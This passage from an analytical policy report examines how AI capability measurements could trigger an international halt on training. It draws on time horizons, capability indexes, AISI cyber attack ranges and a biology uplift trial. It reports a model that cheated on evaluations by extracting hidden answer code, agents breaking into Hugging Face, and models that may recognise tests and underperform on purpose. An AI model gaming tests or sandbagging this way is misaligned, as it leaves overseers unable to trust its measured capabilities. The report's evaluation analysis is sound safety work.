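The curve is a logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β).

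In a March review of its own method, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a β of about 0.6. The model's horizon is therefore about half a day or just over an hour, depending on the success rate a treaty uses.

The right success rate depends on the danger. On the same curve, Opus 4.6 would complete about 40% of tasks that take a person 24 hours, and an attacker may need only one success. But repeated attempts help less than the 40% figure suggests, because a model can fail the same task every time. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

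A 12-hour horizon describes how much human work a model can replace, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The people METR times also come to each task without background, like a new employee, so someone who already knew the code would often need less time.

### How fast horizons have grown

METR's estimates have risen about 200-fold in three years:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
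|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first five rows come from a January update by METR (2026), before METR corrected an error in its calculations. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and noted that its tasks could not measure reliably above that level.

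The measured growth rate depends on the start date. In the January update, the horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The rate also depends on the choice of tasks, since the older set gave a doubling time of 109 days from 2024.

In the earlier example of a 16-hour threshold and a 160-hour danger level, the growth rate since 2019 gives more than 21 months of warning, and the rate since 2024 gives about ten months. Both rates come from the same organisation's data, and a government that opposed a halt could defend using the slower one.

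### When a reading is unclear

A treaty would probably need a threshold well above 16 hours, such as the 59 to 77 hours calculated earlier for a danger level of 160 hours. With the suite METR used in the first half of 2026, inspectors could not have told whether a model had reached 59 hours. None of its 228 tasks was longer than 30 hours. Thirty-one took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

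The uncertainty was large even at 12 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers a 13-fold range, equal to 11 to 15 months of progress at recent rates, which is several times as long as the response the trigger is meant to allow for. The upper end of the interval would have set off a 16-hour trigger, but the central estimate would not, so a treaty has to specify which one counts.

A few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon considerably. When METR left out the tasks whose details are public, about 15% of the total, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from five AI research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said that it had not trained on them. The difference those five tasks make is equal to two to three months of progress at recent rates. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint about 2025, when the leading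 models had horizons of one to four hours and METR had only 14 tasks in that range.

METR's correction in March shows how a technical detail could affect a halt. Its software had been penalising steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat and raised the 50% horizon for strong models. Removing the penalty cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, or four to six weeks of progress. METR also found several other reasonable ways to fit the curve, some of which lowered recent 50% horizons by as much as 35%. If states had stopped training because of the uncorrected figure, they would have needed a rule for deciding whether to resume.

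The clearest failure came in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
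| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. It used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This was a sensible way to advise one company, but a state facing a halt would want more than an expert's impression that a model is roughly on trend.

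The usual rule of counting cheating as failure suits a measure of honest work, but it can make a safety trigger less sensitive. Finding and exploiting flaws in a test environment is the skill that OpenAI's agents used to reach Hugging Face, so a model that is better at it could get a lower task horizon. Inspectors should report the cheating rate separately and treat a high rate as a warning.

Testing capacity is another limit. METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people that gets free computing credits from the companies whose models it tests, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR has published no horizon for some major releases, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It also publishes horizons only after models are public. A treaty body would need more staff, independent funding and access to unreleased models.

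### The shift towards judgement

METR has since widened what it tests. In September, METR (2026) used five tasks to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One was a race to train a small language model, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers public models. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical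 arguments.

These results support an old criticism of the horizon chart. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small, biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. Unlike in much real work, a program marks the answers, no other agents interfere, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences.

AI's time horizons on companies' internal tasks may be much shorter than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on internal tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

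Part of that gap comes from how METR timed its tasks. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field might do one of them up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Drafters could allow for a constant gap by stating the danger level in METR's hours, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. If he is right, a benchmark horizon will increasingly overstate how close models are to automating research, and a trigger based on it will tend to fire early.

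This objection is weaker for cyber attacks. A break-in either works or fails, much like a task in METR's suite, and an agent can often tell whether it has succeeded. Drafters should therefore trust a task horizon more as a sign of danger in cyber security than in AI research, where someone has to decide which questions are worth pursuing.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and tests that run out

Most benchmarks are useful only briefly. Models score near zero, then improve quickly until they get almost everything right, which researchers call saturation. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this leaves no long trend to extend, because nobody has yet built the tests that will challenge the models of a few years from now.

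Scores have risen quickly even on two tests designed to last longer. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The best leading model scored 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 99.9% on the same day with supporting software that used features designed by OpenAI. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, although Epoch AI had corrected the problems in between.

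A threshold of 50% on either test would have given little warning of the scores that followed. Crossing it also would not have shown whether a model was dangerous, since neither test involves a harmful task.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around saturation by joining many benchmarks together. It uses the method of the *Rosetta Stone* study, which gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. A computer then looks for the values that best match the real scores under this formula:

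expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests they did take. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the index rises 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates. Because the two measures track each other this closely, neither is a good independent check on the other. Both also rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, so requiring both to cross a threshold before a treaty takes effect would add less certainty than it seems to.

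The index is also least certain for the strongest models, because few tests are still hard enough to separate them. Indexes can disagree about these models. thezvi notes in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but trails it by three points on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models.

### Acceleration as a signal

Drafters could base a trigger on how fast an index is rising instead of on its level. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast (interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR thinks most of the acceleration comes from using AI to do the research.

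Acceleration matters for a halt because it shortens the warning time. Suppose a model is ten points below a danger level. If the index rises 15 points a year, the parties have eight months to act. At 1.9 times that rate, they have 128 days, which is exactly how long the slow response takes.

The evidence for the acceleration is harder to use. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reservations. The index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Before the report came out, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it,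 but companies also spend on staff and experiments.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could see an unchanged rate of growth apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. The acceleration became clear once METR included internal models. A trigger based on growth would therefore fire late, or never, unless companies had to let inspectors test models before release.

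### How well forecasters have done

Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. METR's first paper found that task horizons doubled every seven months, which implied growth of about 2.4-fold over the next nine months. They grew about sixfold, according to a January article by METR (2026) on the measure's limitations.

An error like this would have halved a treaty's warning time. Drafters who wanted 128 days of warning and assumed a seven-month doubling time could have set the threshold at 66% of the danger level. At the faster rate that followed, they would have had about 64 days.

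The same paper extrapolated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. From there, a doubling time of 89 days would bring the date forward to early 2027, and even the old rate would bring it forward to early 2028.

Individual forecasters have had similar trouble. A METR researcher made predictions about software engineering in January 2026 and a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, called them "much too conservative". The researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, thezvi reports, while METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about double. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median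 expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Some forecasts of real work have erred the other way. By Naam's estimate, *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, overestimated the length of the real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Yet thezvi says that progress is several months ahead of the same scenario. Naam is comparing the length of tasks that AI completes by itself, while thezvi is comparing the overall speed of research, most of which people still do with AI as an assistant. The drafters of a treaty that named "automation of AI research" as its danger would have to specify which of these they meant.

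Long-range forecasts are far less certain. METR noted in a January article that changing the AI Futures model's assumption about how quickly each new doubling gets easier moves the forecast arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. That range is too wide for a treaty to use in setting a date for a halt.

### General skill and particular dangers

Neither a horizon measured on software tasks nor an ECI score shows whether a model can help make a virus. Two models with equal ECI scores may differ greatly in this ability, and developers can make a model safer in this respect without lowering its overall score much.

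METR itself has used time horizons to assess risk. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it considered whether the model would automate AI research, or copy itself and operate outside anyone's control. It judged the risk low partly because the model's time horizon, about 2 hours 42 minutes, was on trend. Both dangers require a model to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes over a long period, and a model that can't do this in ordinary software work is unlikely to manage it in a harmful project.

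Growth in other fields also supports the reply, up to a point. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with areas such as self-driving and visual computer use (operating a computer by looking at its screen), and found similar exponential growth but very different levels. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a lag of about two years if horizons double every four months. In January METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

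General skill therefore seems to explain the direction of progress better than it explains when a particular danger will arrive. A halt triggered by a software time horizon would come two years early for a danger that depends on skills two years behind software, and could come too late for one that depends mainly on knowledge. A model doesn't need to be able to work through a 16-hour task to give a novice accurate advice about a pathogen, one question at a time.

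A short task horizon is more useful evidence than a long one. It is fair evidence against dangers that require long, independent work, provided that the model was trying and did not cheat, but it can't rule out biological risk. A long horizon justifies looking for specific dangers, and inspectors then have to test the skills that each danger requires.

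## Tests of component tasks as triggers

Component-task tests can show which steps a model can already carry out in a cyber attack or in making a virus. It is much harder to tell how close a model that can do most of the steps is to doing all of them.

### How evaluators test the steps

Evaluators start by listing the steps of a task in order. A simple break-in might involve mapping a company's network, stealing a password, moving to a second machine and copying a database. The evaluators can then start the model at the beginning and see how far it gets, or they can use the milestone method, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024. This method starts the model at each step from a prepared position, as if it had already completed the earlier steps, so evaluators can test the late steps even if the model never reaches them by itself.

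Scoring matters as much as the choice of steps. *RangeFactory* (2026), a paper on building simulated networks for these tests, reports both the average share of the attack chain that a model completes and the share of runs in which it completes the whole chain. Suppose one model always gets exactly halfway, and another finishes the whole attack half the time and otherwise fails at the first step. Both average 50% progress, but only the second can complete an attack.

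Comparing full runs with runs from a prepared position can also help explain a failure. If a model can do step 20 from a prepared position but not after doing the first 19 steps itself, the step is probably within its ability, and the model may be losing track of what it has already done.

### Precursors, tripwires and yellow lines

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, call the simpler skills behind a dangerous ability "precursory capabilities". These are "but for" skills, without which the dangerous act would be impossible. To empty a vault, for example, a thief must be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which in turn requires hand-eye coordination. Pistillo and Stix arrange such skills in zones leading up to a red line, the level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They want developers to report each precursor to a government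 AI safety institute as soon as it is found, before releasing the model.

As with other easy tests, evaluators learn more when a model lacks a precursor skill than when it has one, because harmless tasks can require the same skill. But evaluators can be wrong about which skills are necessary, and a model that lacks one may be able to do the dangerous task another way.

Pistillo (2025) goes further in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* by proposing precursors as triggers in company policies. A developer would pause if a model had certain precursors and the developer could not show it was safe. Pistillo acknowledges that any list might be incomplete, that experts might disagree about which skills lead to catastrophe, and that an international standard usually takes about three years to develop. He suggests that companies start with the precursors they already agree on. A treaty could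 do the same, but it would need a quick way to update the list, because time horizons will double nine times in three years if they keep doubling every four months.

Experts can disagree about whether self-replication, a model's ability to make and run copies of itself, is a precursor or a red line. According to Pistillo and Stix, both Anthropic and OpenAI listed it in 2024 as a precursor to dangerous autonomy, alongside skills such as acquiring resources. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites a list of red lines that includes autonomous replication. The same test result could therefore be an early warning under one scheme and an emergency under another. The component tasks also need careful wording, because a model that can copy its weights between two machines in a test has not shown that it can rent computers, pay for them and avoid being shut down.

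Karnofsky's tripwires describe abilities that are already dangerous. Besides the two cyber tripwires, he proposes two for chemical and biological weapons, one for persuasion and one for automating AI research. He looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of causing more than $100 billion. For earlier warning, he suggests easier tests that a model would have to pass before it could pass the hardest one. For biological weapons, people could attempt laboratory tasks modelled on the hardest parts of the work, using a harmless organism.

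Yang and colleagues call their early-warning threshold a "yellow line". Models below it would need only basic testing, and models above it would need stricter safety measures. Shanghai AI Laboratory, where they work, adopted the idea in a 2025 framework written with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that approaching a yellow line leads to more protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on development or release. In July 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the laboratory's own tests found that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyber attack (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*).

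Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" meant to show that a model might reach a dangerous level before the company next runs its tests. This approach is sensible because it accounts for the gap between tests. If a capability doubles every four months and inspectors test every three, the threshold can be no higher than about 59% of the dangerous level. Allowing another 128 days for a slow international response lowers that to about 29%.

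### The arithmetic of a 32-step attack

Suppose that an attack has 32 steps, that a model has the same chance r of completing each one, and that success at one step doesn't affect the others. The model's chance of completing the attack is r^32. Small improvements at each step then add up to a large improvement overall:

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps if they are independent | Possible range if they are not independent |
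|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 0% to 90% |
| 95% | 19% | 0% to 95% |
| 98% | 52% | 36% to 98% |
| 99% | 72% | 68% to 99% |

Raising the success rate at each step from 90% to 98% looks like modest progress on a component test, but it makes a complete attack about 15 times as likely. A 90% score could therefore be reassuring today and give very little warning of what the next model can do.

A model that can notice and fix its mistakes is more likely to complete the attack. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), a paper on networks of AI agents, gives a formula for the effect at each step. If a model catches a fraction v of its errors, its success rate rises from r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − v). A model that gets each step right 90% of the time and catches half its errors has an effective rate of 95%, so it completes the attack 19% of the time instead of 3%. If it catches four-fifths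 of its errors, it completes the attack 52% of the time. A test that allows only one try at each step would not measure this improvement.

Steps are also often not independent. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for systems made of many agents, points out that components often share the same model, data or infrastructure, so they can fail together. In a cyber attack, a model that knows the target's software well may succeed at every step, while one that doesn't may fail at most. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and its failures all fall in the same tenth of attempts, it completes the whole attack 90% of the time.

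The last column of the table gives the limits on the success rate for the whole attack when nothing is known about how the steps are related. The upper limit is the success rate on the hardest step, because a model can't complete the attack more often than it completes that step. The lower limit is 100% minus the sum of the failure rates for each step, or 0% if that sum is 100% or more. At 90% success per step, component tests alone are consistent with almost any success rate for the whole attack.

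### What the UK's attack range showed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whole attack chains as well as separate steps. Its main cyber range, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network for practising attacks. The full attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of the attack. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

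Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The best result therefore went from half the steps to a complete attack in about two months, less than the 128 days a slow response might take. A trigger set at 16 steps would have fired too late to prevent a danger that began with the first complete attack.

The average number of steps completed is also a poor guide to how often a model will finish. If every step were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply about 95% success at each step and about a 22% chance of finishing. The model finished none of its 10 attempts. By the same calculation, Mythos Preview should have finished 46% of the time, but it finished 30%. Ten attempts are too few to rule out bad luck, but a likely explanation is that a few steps are much harder than the rest and stop many runs.

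AISI's other range supports this explanation. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only seven steps, according to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested never finished it. The newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts, half as often as it finished the 32-step attack. The number of steps left is therefore a poor guide to the remaining difficulty.

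Tests of isolated skills gave less warning than the full range. The trade publication UC Today notes that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level challenges, about the same as its rivals. It stood out for its performance on the 32-step attack. By contrast, GPT-5.5 solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrower tests every time when given enough computation, but failed to finish that attack in 7 of 10 attempts.

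Results also depend on how many tokens an evaluator allows. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens and found that models were still improving at that limit. A trigger based on a range therefore has to set a token limit, and inspectors should assume that a determined attacker could use more.

Even a complete run on the range is only a precursor signal for attacks on well-protected companies, because the model starts with access to the network, faces no defenders, and is not penalized for setting off alarms. Some real systems are no harder to attack, though. In a separate experiment, AISI found that a model could discover a five-step attack through a misconfigured cloud system for under £150 in tokens. The attack would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data.

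### The biology trial

The best public evidence from biology points the other way. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do real laboratory work. Leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI chatbots, while the other could use both, including leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed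 the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. AI seemed to help with some of the steps. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but this difference was just short of significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

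AI did not help more beginners complete the whole process, though anyone who looked only at the individual steps would have concluded that it made them more capable of producing a virus. Part of the reason is that the models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

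The trial is much weaker evidence that AI doesn't help at all. There were only nine complete successes, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range was wide and included no benefit. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes at the assembly step.

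### Estimating the whole from its parts

If a model rarely or never completes a dangerous task, evaluators may try to estimate its chance of success from how well it does on the individual steps. In the milestone method, they multiply the estimated success rates for each milestone. In expert best-of-N, a human expert guides the model, and evaluators adjust the result to account for the help. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compares both methods with running the whole task many times.

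Both methods gave steadier estimates than the plain approach, but the estimates were biased. Højmark and colleagues found that the milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks because it makes restrictive assumptions about how the model will do them. For example, a model may find a route that skips a milestone. Expert best-of-N underestimated the rate on every task, and by a larger margin. Underestimates are worse than overestimates for a safety trigger because they make it more likely that the trigger won't fire when it should.

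The error can also go the other way. In AISI's tests, a calculation that treated all 32 steps as equally hard would have overestimated how often both Claude models finished. Drafters can't correct the error with a fixed adjustment, because its direction depends on the task and on how the evaluators divided it.

A model that fails every attempt at every milestone has produced the most reassuring result it can. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out how much reassurance this should give. That depends mostly on what happens after a failure. An attacker that must start over after each failure needs an unbroken run of successes, while one that keeps its progress can retry the current step until it works.

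In one example, a task has four milestones and a model has failed ten times at each. The evaluators want 97.5% confidence that the model has no more than a 1% chance of completing the task. If every failure means starting again, the test results support that claim for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If progress is saved, the results support it for only 10 attempts.

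Real attackers usually keep at least some of their progress. A stolen password still works after the next step fails, unless someone notices and changes it, and a failed experiment doesn't destroy the cells left in the freezer. Ten failures at each step are therefore weak evidence that an attacker with thousands of attempts would fail. The calculation also assumes that the model will do no better in the real world than in the test. The test can't confirm this, particularly if the model deliberately underperformed.

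### When partial success is good evidence

Partial success is most informative when the model completes the steps in order during one attempt, and when the remaining steps are similar to ones it can already do. It is also more informative when mistakes have minor consequences and the model can quickly tell whether a step worked, because it can then make up for low reliability by trying again. Cyber attacks on poorly defended networks meet most of these conditions. The 16 steps Opus 4.6 completed were a good sign that a complete attack was coming, though they didn't show how soon.

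A test of component tasks is much less informative when evaluators test the steps separately, when one unsolved step can block everything after it, or when a person has to carry out the model's advice by hand. All three were true of written biology tests. They measured knowledge, but participants in the trial also needed practical skill and correct materials, and a mistake could delay them by days.

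Drafters should avoid a trigger such as "the model completes 75% of the steps in an attack". They could instead identify the few steps that currently stop models, and have inspectors test each one repeatedly with the earlier steps already done. Success on all of these steps would be a much more serious warning than success on several more easy ones. Inspectors would still need to test models on the full attack, in case a model could do each step but not keep track of the whole.

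This works less well for biology, because a realistic test is slow. Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks, and they published the results almost six months after it ended. If inspectors began a similar trial when a new model appeared and reported on the day it finished, the trial and a 128-day response would together take about six months. A treaty could save some of that time by requiring a trial as soon as a model could reliably give correct advice on the steps that the 2025 models got wrong, such as choosing DNA sequences and materials. Passing tests of those steps would remove one of the main reasons to think that the 2025 result still applied, though it would not show that a beginner could make a virus.

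## Setting the threshold between false alarms and missed dangers

No signal separates dangerous models from safe ones perfectly. A lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also stops more harmless training. The right level depends partly on how reliable the signal is, how common dangerous models are, and how the harm a halt would cause compares with the harm it would prevent.

### The four outcomes of an alarm

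| | Danger was near | Danger was not near |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | Hit | False alarm |
| Trigger does not fire | Miss | Correct silence |

Three rates follow from these outcomes:

- Sensitivity is the share of real dangers that set off the trigger: hits / (hits + misses).
- The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that set it off: false alarms / (false alarms + correct silences).
- The share of alarms that are true is hits / (hits + false alarms).

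People often confuse a trigger's false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe cases that set it off, with the share of its alarms that are false. A trigger with a false-alarm rate of 10% can still produce mostly false alarms if safe cases greatly outnumber dangerous ones.

In an invented example, the next generation of models has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and a signal detects 90% of dangerous generations but also fires for 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such generations, 20 would be dangerous, and the signal would detect 18 of them. It would also fire for 98 of the 980 safe ones, so only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16%, would be correct.

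The signal is still informative, since an alarm raises the probability of danger from 2% to 16% and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.2%. But the probability of danger after an alarm depends heavily on the starting probability. If 20% of generations were dangerous, 69% of alarms would be true, compared with only 2% of alarms if 0.2% of generations were dangerous. Two governments that disagree about how close the danger is can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same alarm.

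Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If inspectors check every three months for two years, with a 10% false-alarm rate each time, they have a 57% chance of at least one false alarm even if no model is ever dangerous. Keeping that chance to 10% would require a false-alarm rate of about 1.3% per check.

### Combining two signals

Drafters could require two signals to agree before a halt, or let either one trigger one. The table assumes both signals are as good as the one in the example. A correlation of 0 means their errors are independent, and a correlation of 1 would mean they always agree.

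| Rule | Correlation | Share of alarms that are true | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | – | 16% | 10% |
| Both signals | 0 | 62% | 19% |
| Both signals | 0.5 | 24% | 15% |
| Either signal | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Either signal | 0.5 | 12% | 6% |

The errors of real AI signals are probably correlated, which would make the "both" rule less effective than it looks when signals are assumed to be independent. For example, a model that is unusually good at tasks a computer can mark could set off false alarms on both the Epoch Capabilities Index and time horizons, and a model that recognises tests and deliberately does badly could escape several at once. With a correlation of 0.5, requiring both signals is only modestly better at avoiding false alarms than using one, and accepting either signal misses about five times as many dangers as it would if the signals were independent.

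Correlation also affects repeated checks. If all eight checks shared the same error, the chance of any false alarm would be 10% instead of 57%. But a false alarm would recur every three months, and people could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation. Drafters should combine signals that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as a record of training compute and a hands-on test of a cyber attack.

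### The cost-loss rule

The share of true alarms doesn't settle whether to halt. Weather forecasters use a simple rule for such decisions, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to work by Ångström in 1922. Someone can pay a cost C for protection or risk a loss L. If the probability of bad weather is p, the expected loss without protection is p × L, so protection pays when:

p > C / L

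Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives an example in which protection costs a tenth of the loss, so people should act when the probability of the loss is above 10%.

Suppose that a halt costs 5 units and prevents a loss of 100. The cost-loss ratio is 5%, so the parties should not halt at the starting probability of 2%, but they should after an alarm raises it to 16%. Although the alarm is probably false, halting would cost 5 units and avoid an expected loss of about 16.

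In this example, the signal affects the decision only if the cost-loss ratio is between about 0.2% and 16%. If the ratio is lower, the parties should halt even without an alarm, and if it is higher, they should keep training even after one. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes that a forecast is most valuable when the ratio equals the underlying probability of the event, which here is 2%.

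Adding up the cost of every halt and every missed danger shows which trigger is best. These totals are for 1,000 generations, with independent signals and a halt that costs 5 units:

| Rule | Total cost if a catastrophe costs 100 | Total cost if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never halt | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Always halt | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| One signal | 780 | 2,580 |
| Both signals | 510 | 3,930 |
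| Either signal | 1,050 | 1,230 |

Requiring both signals does the least harm when a catastrophe is 20 times as bad as a halt, but accepting either signal is much better when a catastrophe is 200 times as bad. Engineers therefore can't choose between these rules by studying the signals alone. *Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on the economics of deliberate flaws, calls a threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant".

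The loss in the rule should include only what the halt would prevent. A halt prevents very little if developers train the same dangerous model after it ends. If safety work during the halt removes a quarter of the risk, the loss prevented falls from 100 to 25, the ratio rises to 20%, and an alarm with a 16% chance of being true no longer justifies stopping.

### Keeping options open

The cost-loss rule treats each decision as final, but a government that halts training can usually resume it later, whereas a catastrophe may be permanent. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed this kind of choice for land such as wilderness, which people can develop later but can't easily restore. They found that waiting has extra value if people can learn more before committing themselves. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which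 the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

Suppose that continuing to train has a 90% chance of a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of a loss of 80. The expected result is a gain of 1, so continuing looks worthwhile. But if a year's delay loses 1 and lets the parties learn whether the model is dangerous, they can continue only if it is safe, which raises their expected gain to 8. If they learn nothing during the year, they lose 1 with no benefit from the delay.

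The main difficulty in applying this argument to AI is that a halt might not teach decision-makers anything. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Some information about AI does arrive this way, since researchers can keep studying existing models, but they also learn from building stronger ones, which a halt would prevent.

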